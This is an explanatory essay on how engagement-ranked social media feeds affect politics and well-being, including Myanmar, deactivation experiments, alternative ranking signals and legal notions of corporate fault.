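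Leaving a platform should have a larger effect than turning off its algorithm if people keep their old accounts when the algorithm is off. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for a few weeks in 2018, polarization fell. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook for six weeks became slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, groups and advertising along with the ranking, so these trials can't show how much of the change the ranking caused.

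The 2020 election was also an unusual time to look for changes of mind. Americans were hearing about the candidates from television, family and neighbors, and most voters had already decided. A feed might have more influence on a new or unfamiliar subject. That fits the X experiment, which changed views on current events but not party loyalty.

### What a trial on individuals leaves out

In all the field experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed. Like a platform's own A/B tests, these trials cannot detect harm that affects the treatment and control groups equally.

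A ranking's effect on what people post matters especially when those people are politicians. Polish parties told Facebook's researchers that the 2018 ranking had made their posts more negative. Suppose a party responds to a new ranking by publishing 16 attacks in every 20 posts instead of 10. A trial that gives half of the party's followers a chronological feed would show no difference, because both halves would read 16 attacks, six more than before. The change may also reach people who never open Facebook, through speeches, television and the laws that an angrier parliament passes.

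An experiment to measure how ranking changes politics, beyond its effect on individual readers, would have to vary the ranking for whole countries or regions and compare what politicians publish as well as what voters think. Platforms have sometimes launched features in some countries first, so the data for such comparisons probably exist. Outsiders can also compare places before and after a change, but Poland had an angry political contest of its own in those years, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the ranking. The trials on individual users therefore give an upper bound on how much a feed changes its readers within a few months, but very little evidence of how much ranking has changed politics.

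### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook's feed is that it contributed to mass killing. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts in western Myanmar, the army began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before the campaign, Buddhist nationalists and people working for the military had used Facebook to call the Rohingya animals, invaders or terrorists.

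The United Nations Human Rights Council had appointed a fact-finding mission on Myanmar earlier that year. In its 2018 report, the mission drew on hundreds of interviews with victims and witnesses, along with satellite images, photographs and documents, and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. It also examined what people had been posting, and called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It said the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission didn't claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation to examine this.

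The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar found strong evidence of the crimes and of hateful posts on Facebook, but it didn't isolate the effect of the feed's ranking. Much of the report's case against Facebook would also apply to a chronological feed, because it concerns posts that the company should have removed. Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese. In November 2018, after commissioning its own report, the company agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

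Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's engagement-based algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had contributed substantially to abuses against them. Amnesty interviewed Rohingya refugees, activists and former Meta staff, and used the internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied. In one of its examples, from 2014, activists in Myanmar persuaded Facebook to offer stickers with peaceful messages that people could post under hateful content. According to the activists, the software counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people.

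If the activists were right, this is an almost pure case of a metric rewarding a harm that nobody specified. But they were watching the posts without access to the ranking data. The internal documents that Amnesty cites are firsthand evidence of what Facebook's staff believed about engagement ranking, but much of the research in them concerned other countries or the platform as a whole.

Facebook introduced its meaningful social interactions metric in January 2018, about five months after the massacres began, so that metric can't have caused them. But the feed already ranked posts by predicted likes, comments and shares in 2017, so the dates don't rule out Amnesty's broader accusation. The soldiers and propagandists intended the harm they did, and if the ranking played a part, it gave them a larger audience than they would otherwise have had. The American experiments don't show how large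 that audience was, since they tested a different feed on people who had many other sources of news and weren't facing an army. Meta owns the records of who saw those posts in 2017 and whether the ranking or a friend's reshare put them there.

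## Does the feed leave its users worse off?

The most common complaint about feeds is that scrolling makes people unhappy, especially teenagers. This complaint combines three claims. The first is that the platform as a whole, including friends' photos, groups and advertisements, lowers well-being. The second is that it does so for adolescents, whom most of the best studies leave out. The third is that the ranking objective is responsible. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the others, since a platform could make people miserable for reasons unrelated to how it orders posts.

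### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main sample was people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and placed a lower dollar value on it.

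Two years later, some of the same economists ran a much larger version with Meta, on the same terms as the 2020 feed experiments, so the company could not block the results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so everyone experienced leaving and knew they were in a study about it. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

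| Effect of five extra weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state (standard deviations) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Less depression | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Less anxiety | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Time on the app per day | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Time on all phone apps per day | −9 minutes | no clear change |

These are small effects. The gain in happiness from leaving Facebook is equivalent to about 5 in 100 people moving up one step on a five-step scale, for example from "sometimes" happy to "often". Leaving Facebook produced 22% of the overall gain from an average psychological treatment, and leaving Instagram produced 15%. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result isn't significant once the researchers adjust for the 61 outcomes they tested in the whole project.

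Seven earlier trials, each lasting at least a week, found a higher average gain of 0.11 standard deviations, but they had far fewer participants and their individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. The larger trial is the better guide to the average user, though fewer than 1% of the people invited finished it.

People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, including on TikTok and YouTube (last two rows of the table). The trial therefore mostly compared one app with a mixture of others, many of which also rank by engagement. Any harm that all such feeds share would largely cancel out in that comparison, so taking people off ranked feeds altogether might do more good than taking them off one app did.

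### Project Mercury

Meta also ran a deactivation study, which became public in November 2025 when a court unsealed filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project called Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others, according to Meta's internal documents. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

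Some employees disagreed. According to Firstpost, one wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison." The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

In a reply carried by Fast Company, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people's beliefs about Facebook shaped what they reported after leaving it. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for them may well feel better after quitting. The objection is reasonable, and it applies to every study of this type, since participants know they have left Facebook. The election trial reduced the problem by having the control group leave too, and still found a gain, though its researchers concede that they can't exclude such effects entirely.

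The press accounts of Mercury give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Without those figures, its one-week result is little help in estimating how much harm Facebook does, because one-week trials of about 150 people each, run outside the company, have produced both the smallest and the largest estimates on record. The result agrees in direction with the published trials. It is mainly useful as evidence of what Meta knew, though the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote in the filings.

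### Facebook comes to college

Paying individuals to leave can't show what happens when a whole community joins. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studies this using Facebook's staged expansion across American colleges. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and gradually reached other colleges before opening to the public in September 2006. By September 2005, around 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. The paper combines the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

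The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that one college gets Facebook in 2004 and another in late 2005. Between two surveys in that interval, the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 25% to 28% at the first college and from 25% to 26% at the second. The researchers assume that the first college would also have had a 1-point rise without Facebook, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. The estimate is unreliable if the two colleges were already on different trends. This is a real concern because Facebook reached selective colleges earlier, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. The researchers tested for different trends in several ways and also compared students at the same college who had spent different lengths of time with the site, and the result held.

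Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on an index, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. That is as much as if the number of students with depression had risen from 25 to 27 in every 100. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them most at risk, and more of those students were diagnosed with depression and took antidepressants.

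The likely cause was social comparison. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more, perhaps because they could now see the parties they were missing. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not their beliefs about other drugs, which fits what students were posting at the time. The researchers found no significant evidence that the site harmed students by disrupting their lives with too much internet use.

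*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out that the early site Braghieri and his colleagues studied had profiles and friend requests but no feed of content to rank. If they are right, a social network can harm its users without any engagement optimization.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Besides surveying how people feel, researchers can measure whether people spend their time as they had planned. Kleinberg's model of impulsive and reflective users describes the gap between planned and actual use in theory, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, summarize an experiment that measured it. In 2020 they persuaded about 2,000 American adults to install an Android app that recorded their phone use, and they counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media.

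Economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people plan to cut down and then don't. To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

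They measured self-control by letting other participants set a daily time limit on each app, which was blocked once the limit was reached. Someone with perfect self-control has no use for such a limit, but 89% of those offered the feature used it without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

An economic model fitted to these results implies that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. One likely reason for the gap is that people don't fully recognize their own weakness, as Allcott and colleagues concluded in the original paper, and so set their limits too loosely. Self-control problems added less than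 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%.

People can spend too long on something without being harmed by it overall. The payments raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration, while the gain from the limits (0.04) could have been due to chance. Neither had a significant effect on depression or anxiety. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They compared this with estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond what they pay.

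The experiment took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have become much more prominent since then. Participants had help choosing their limits, and the feature would probably have had less effect without it. The 31% estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for adults in 2020, but it might be too low for people on today's video feeds.

### Staying because everyone else does

The estimates in the hundreds of billions come from asking people how much money they would need to give up a platform while others stay on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that this question can mislead. A student may demand a lot of money to leave Instagram because all her friends are there, but still prefer that nobody used it.

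In experiments with real money at stake, Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other people stayed. The students then said what they would pay, or would need to be paid, for everyone at their college to leave together. The 2023 working paper reported that users wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay $28 for everybody to leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

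Compared with her present situation, a TikTok user values leaving TikTok by herself at −$59 and a college without TikTok at +$28. The $87 difference is how much worse it is for her to be off TikTok when everyone else is on it than when nobody is. The usual method values TikTok at $59 for this user, although by her own account it leaves her $28 worse off.

The result undermines the reassuring comparison between $20 billion of overuse and much larger benefits, at least for students on these two apps. It also suggests why trials that pay individuals to leave an app find small gains. Their friends stay on it, so missing out may offset some of the benefit. The college rollout estimate, which captures a whole community changing at once, was about 40% larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, though the students were younger and the product was very different. Still, what people would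 pay measures only what they want. A student might want TikTok gone because it wastes time or because she dislikes its effect on conversation, without being depressed by it.

### The dispute over adolescents

Most of the public argument is about people under 18, but none of these studies included any, apart perhaps from a few first-year students in the college survey.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the strongest case for a large effect. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose sharply in the early 2010s in the United States and several other countries, just as smartphones and social media took over their free time. The rise was larger among girls, who use visual social media more than boys do. Haidt thinks the apps do harm by displacing sleep and time with friends, breaking up attention and fostering addiction. He also argues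 that a teenager who quits alone becomes isolated, so the full benefit would appear only if teenagers quit together. Bursztyn and his colleagues measured the same trap among college students.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, rejected this in a review of the book for *Nature* the same year. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no, small or mixed associations. Studies that follow young people over time tend to find that those who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Other possible causes of depression among American teenagers, such as economic hardship and violence, also need to be considered.

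In 2019, Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski reported one of the best-known numbers on the sceptical side. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his allies answered that the measure mixed social media with television and computers, and girls with boys, and that the link is clearly stronger for girls on social media. Orben's later work gives some support to looking at narrower groups. In British data, heavier social media use was associated with lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at about 11 to 13, boys at about 14 and 15, and both at around 19.

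A December 2023 review by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, though the committee accepted that it can harm some young people and help others. In 2025 Valerio Capraro, Haidt and a panel of over 120 researchers published a draft consensus statement. The panel largely agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use is associated with attention problems and signs of addiction. These findings are correlational, and Odgers never denied a correlation.

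Both camps have relied heavily on correlations, but the election trial gives a reason to trust that evidence less. Allcott and his colleagues used their own data to check what they would have concluded without an experiment. They compared heavy users with light ones, and then the same people at different times, with the usual statistical controls. These estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. If that is also true of teenagers, neither a strong correlation nor one of 0.06 settles whether Haidt is right.

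The trial also came closer than any earlier one to testing the disputed group. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, and no other group on Instagram improved by even half as much. This fits the worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned to look at that group, and the difference between the four groups of age and sex was not quite significant (p = 0.062). On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger people.

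Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The estimated effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large for people of that age. Allcott and his colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the increase, because leaving an app for five weeks while everyone else still uses it is a poor model of growing up with it. Braghieri and his colleagues calculated, on assumptions they call relatively strong, that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. Neither figure supports the view that social media is the main cause of the decline in young people's mental health, though an effect of either size would matter.

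In March 2026, in K.G.M. v. Meta, a jury found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms, but a verdict in one plaintiff's case isn't an estimate of the average effect on users.

The best-supported view seems to be that social media probably makes some young women somewhat unhappier. We don't know whether it does more than that to 13-year-olds, because the large randomized trials enrolled adults.

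### Was it the ranking?

| Study | People | What changed | Effect on well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 deactivation | 1,637 | All of Facebook removed for four weeks | +0.09 |
| 2020 deactivation | 17,802 on Facebook, 13,480 on Instagram | The whole app removed for five more weeks | +0.060 and +0.041 |
| College rollout | Over 430,000 survey responses | A network without a feed arrived | −0.085 |
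| Payments to cut use | About 2,000, some of them paid | Less time on six kinds of app | +0.09 |

No study in the table changes only the ranking, so an app that showed the same friends' posts in chronological order might be just as bad for people, or worse.

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the closest thing to a test of ranking, ranked tweets left readers slightly happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious than the newest tweets did. Such reactions may be brief, since the changes in emotion that Piccardi's team produced had disappeared by the final survey. These results don't show how a year of ranked tweets affects a person.

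Ranking may matter less than critics suppose. If the harm comes from users comparing themselves with friends, its source is friends' posts, and a chronological feed is full of them. Facebook's 2018 change, which Zuckerberg presented as good for well-being, ranked those posts higher. That might have helped people who wanted conversation and hurt people who felt left out. The published findings from that period don't settle the question, because they concern political anger and whether users thought the feed had improved.

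Ranking could also do harm by keeping people on the app for longer than they intend. Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent 20% less time on the platform, so engagement ranking does hold attention. In the phone experiment, about a third of use was time people would rather not spend. But that experiment also covered browsers and Snapchat messages, and it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from ranking and how much from notifications, endless scrolling or boredom. Instagram users who moved to a chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so if one company gave up engagement ranking, its users might just spend their excess hours on other apps.

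The direct test is hard because the effect may be very small. Leaving Facebook completely improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations. If the benefit is proportional to time away, a chronological feed that cuts time by 20% would improve mood by roughly 0.012. The election trial, with almost 18,000 people, could measure Facebook's effect only to within about 0.03 either way. A trial of the same kind would need some 230,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting 0.012. If ranking affects mood through the content people see rather than the time they spend, the effect could be much larger and easier to detect, or it could point the other way. Twitter kept nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed, which would have been more than enough, but the published analyses of that group cover politics and activity, not how its members felt.

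## Can the metric be repaired, and at what cost?

Nobody has measured how much of users' unhappiness a feed's ranking causes. A company could still change the ranking if the change cost little, but it would need something to rank by other than clicks, comments and minutes spent. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the alternatives, which they call non-engagement signals. Their review grew out of a one-day workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms, so parts of it rest on results the companies have never published.

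### Four substitutes

A platform can survey people about individual posts, asking whether each was worth their time, much as YouTube asks for star ratings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Asking about the platform as a whole is simpler but not sensitive enough to changes in ranking. Even Facebook's 2018 ranking change raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%.

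Few users see a survey, and Meta (2026) calls the answers "extremely sparse". Platforms such as YouTube therefore use a model to predict the missing ones. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Meta's model takes the company's existing engagement predictions as inputs, so it may carry over some of the bias that the surveys were meant to correct.

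Publishers can't easily rig a survey because the platform picks respondents at random, but the platform itself can rig one by choosing the wording. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Platforms give users controls such as blocking an account, muting a word or reporting a post. Facebook's update to Reels, its short-video feed, included a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). On most platforms, only a few percent of people use any control besides "follow". Defaults make a large difference. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

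Users rarely click to reject a post, but the few clicks are still informative. In 2022 Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict which posts users would dislike, and ranked posts partly by those predictions. Its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people also report or block posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms cap the weight of these signals or score how trustworthy each user is.

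Paid raters, or software trained on their judgments, can give each post a quality score for accuracy, toxicity or clickbait. The same score applies to every viewer, so sparse data is less of a problem.

These scores can be gamed too. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) cites two insiders who said policy staff limited the detector to groups because on pages it would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied a political motive. He said opponents could sink a page by flooding it with toxic comments, which is a fair objection whatever the motive was.

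A bridging system favors posts that people approve of across groups that usually disagree. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, and 50% of each party like another. Both posts average 50%, but a score that multiplies the two shares gives the first 0.09 and the second 0.25. Twitter used a related method to choose which user-written fact-checks to display, and its researchers found that the chosen fact-checks were more helpful.

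Bridging needs people from both groups to see the same post, which a personalized feed makes less likely. A coordinated group could also pose as the other side, disagreeing on unimportant posts and then endorsing the one it wants to promote. A true report that one side doesn't want to hear would also score badly.

### How twenty young adults ordered a feed

All four substitutes rest on the assumption that what people endorse differs from what they react to. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to measure that difference among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They reacted to reliable and unreliable sources about equally, but gave significantly more coins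 to the reliable ones.

Twenty participants then acted as designers. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), named the values that should guide that person's feed, and ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the posts by the engagement they had originally received.

Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares two ranked lists from the top down. At each depth it calculates the share of items that both lists contain so far, then averages these shares, giving more weight to those near the top. The orders A-B-C and C-B-A, for example, share no items at depth one, half at depth two and all at depth three.

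The participants' feeds overlapped less with the engagement ranking than randomly generated feeds did (p = 0.01, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation). If people had ignored engagement, their feeds would have overlapped with the ranking about as much as the random ones did, so they seem to have pushed down or discarded many of the posts that had drawn the most reactions.

This is a small study, and its design made finding a gap more likely. Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose survey answers showed no gap, and they asked participants to think about values before ordering anything. Participants were also deciding what somebody else should see, which encourages more high-minded choices than choosing for oneself. The engagement order was the same for everyone, whereas a real feed predicts each person's reactions.

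Four participants produced something close to the engagement order. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company wants people to stay on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. A ranking built on stated preferences would have the same problem with users who can't tell which outlets are reliable.

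### Does a better feed pay for itself?

According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for it. If bad posts eventually drive people away, then removing them serves the company in the long run, even though it lowers engagement.

The best public evidence for this comes from Facebook, which gave a random group of users a ranking that used fewer quality scores. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would therefore have favored dropping the quality scores, even though doing so reduced activity in the long run. Similarly, YouTube temporarily lost watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

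At Facebook, however, the largest effects came from the scores against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Both annoy the people who click on them, but readers who enjoy election falsehoods have no such reason to leave. The argument that repairs make up for the losses they cause is therefore strongest for harms that users notice and dislike, which excludes much of what critics worry about.

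In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it flagged. This reduced the amount of objectionable material users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote in a summary. The engineers then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions held steady, and the company approved that version.

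Sessions count visits, so this fix reduced a measure of retention itself. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of the drop or the length of the test, and the visits might have come back. A Facebook spokesman said the company never decides on a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. Still, the outcome resembles the condition Zuckerberg reportedly set for extending the downstream MSI fix, that it shouldn't reduce MSI much.

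Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys increased retention, though several platforms said privately that some of their survey models correlated with it. Meta has since published some evidence in *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, which describes a survey in 18 countries that asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether users would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%.

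The researchers then used predicted answers to the first question to move videos up or down in a live 14-day test. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

The question that worked asks how likely people are to return, which is the company's goal. A person who can't stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely", so the question has the same weakness as session length. The question about value didn't help predict the next day's visits. This is weak evidence about long-run retention, but it doesn't support the idea that what people find worthwhile is also what brings them back.

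Meta also ranks Reels using surveys that ask viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta claims gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Social Media Today reports Meta's figures, in which the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. Better matching should reduce wasted time, but, like YouTube's star ratings, it does little against falsehoods that viewers enjoy.

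### Five rankings on three platforms

Companies publish the tests they choose to publish. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested substitutes without the platforms' help, using a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Researchers had submitted ideas to a competition. The organizers used three of these and added two of their own:

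- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
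- *Add News* inserted items from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 American election and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the new rankings or to their normal feeds. Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they rated their own party lower. *Add News* (0.044) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) had statistically significant effects individually, and the estimated effects of the other three were in the same direction.

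The effect is tiny and significant only at the 5% level in a study with ten main outcomes. The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because publishers would adapt to it. This is plausible given how publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 change, but nobody has tested it.

The new rankings cut active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and raised it by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention, and that at least one platform could reduce hostility and gain active time at once. However, *Diverse Approval*, the ranking closest to pure bridging, lowered time on X.

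Facebook's loss of 22 seconds a day is larger than it sounds. For someone who spends half an hour a day on the site, it would be about 1.2% of that time, more than twice the temporary dip YouTube accepted when it demoted tabloid videos.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the clearest negative effect on users' experience. The researchers don't know why experiences worsened, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the inserted items may have displaced posts people cared about. A platform that ranked by user satisfaction might have rejected *Add News*, the change that did most to reduce hostility.

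### When "nuance" meant length

The same project shows how a replacement proxy can reward something nobody asked for. Stray and colleagues planned to use a nuance classifier from Google's set in both *Uprank Bridging* rankings, but removed it after finding that, because of poor training data, it responded mostly to comment length.

If a platform had launched it anyway, a 300-word rant would tend to rank above a one-sentence correction, and commenters who wanted an audience would learn to pad their comments. Long comments take longer to read, so time spent might well rise, and an A/B test could make the change look like a success. A metric chosen to improve conversation would then reward long-windedness as a side effect.

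The researchers found the fault by checking what the classifier was responding to. They also dropped its scores for profanity and flirtation, which had flagged too many constructive posts. A platform could make the same checks, but it would have to repeat them as writers adapted.

### Was the harm unavoidable?

Any metric that replaces engagement will have errors and can be gamed, so it will also have some unwanted effects. But some of the harms of the engagement years were avoidable. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions and YouTube demoted tabloid videos, and neither had a lasting loss of activity. Lost activity therefore can't explain why the companies didn't make these changes earlier, although uncertainty about how much they would lose might.

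In the "bad for the world" experiments, by contrast, the stronger version showed people fewer of the posts they considered harmful, but it also reduced visits. Facebook therefore had the technical means to avoid the harm that remained, and calling that harm unavoidable assumes that visits could not be allowed to fall.

A single company might reasonably fear that users would take those visits to a competitor. It could keep a random group of users on the stronger version for a year or two to measure how many it would lose for good. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't keep such groups for longer than a business quarter, and many tie employees' performance reviews to engagement. An engineer judged on this quarter's sessions has little reason to run the longer test.

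## When does a known side effect count as a choice?

In 2020 Facebook launched the weaker version of its "bad for the world" ranking because the stronger one reduced visits. Probably nobody at Facebook wanted people to see the objectionable posts that remained, but the engineers had measured the stronger version's effects, so they knew the weaker one would leave more of those posts in the feed. Whether Facebook chose to show them depends on how closely knowing about a harm resembles wanting it, which lawyers and philosophers have long debated.

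### Grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, defines four guilty states of mind. A pure accident falls below all four, and nobody is at fault for it.

| Grade | State of mind | Example from a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | An owner ranks false stories higher to swing an election |
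| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | A firm's tests show that a new ranking spreads more false stories, and it launches the ranking for other reasons |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | Staff warn that the ranking probably spreads false stories, and managers keep it without checking |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | A firm rewards comments and never considers that quarrels produce them |
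| Accident | The person neither knew nor should have known | A sudden fault fills the feed with violent videos |

Most lawsuits against platforms are civil, and civil negligence is easier to prove. A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, whether or not anyone there noticed the risk. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

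B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a ranking change would cost a company $50 million a year in advertising, and that without it 40 million users each suffer $2 worth of harm. The total harm is $80 million, so the company should make the change. But hardly anyone sues over $2. The people who do sue say that the harm to them was enormous, so a jury hears about a few severe cases and seldom about the whole audience.

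A company can know about a side effect on its feed but only risk the harm to people that may follow from it. Facebook knew from its own research that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts, but it had much weaker evidence that those posts changed anyone's vote or mood. Later experiments found effects on attitudes that ranged from undetectable to small.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge when someone believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. It is harder to say what a company knows, because the employee who knows about a harm may not be the one who decides. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, but other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way.

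### Intending and foreseeing

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose. In its usual form it has four conditions:

- The act itself is good or at least neutral.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The harm is not the means to the good effect.
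- The good is important enough to justify the harm.

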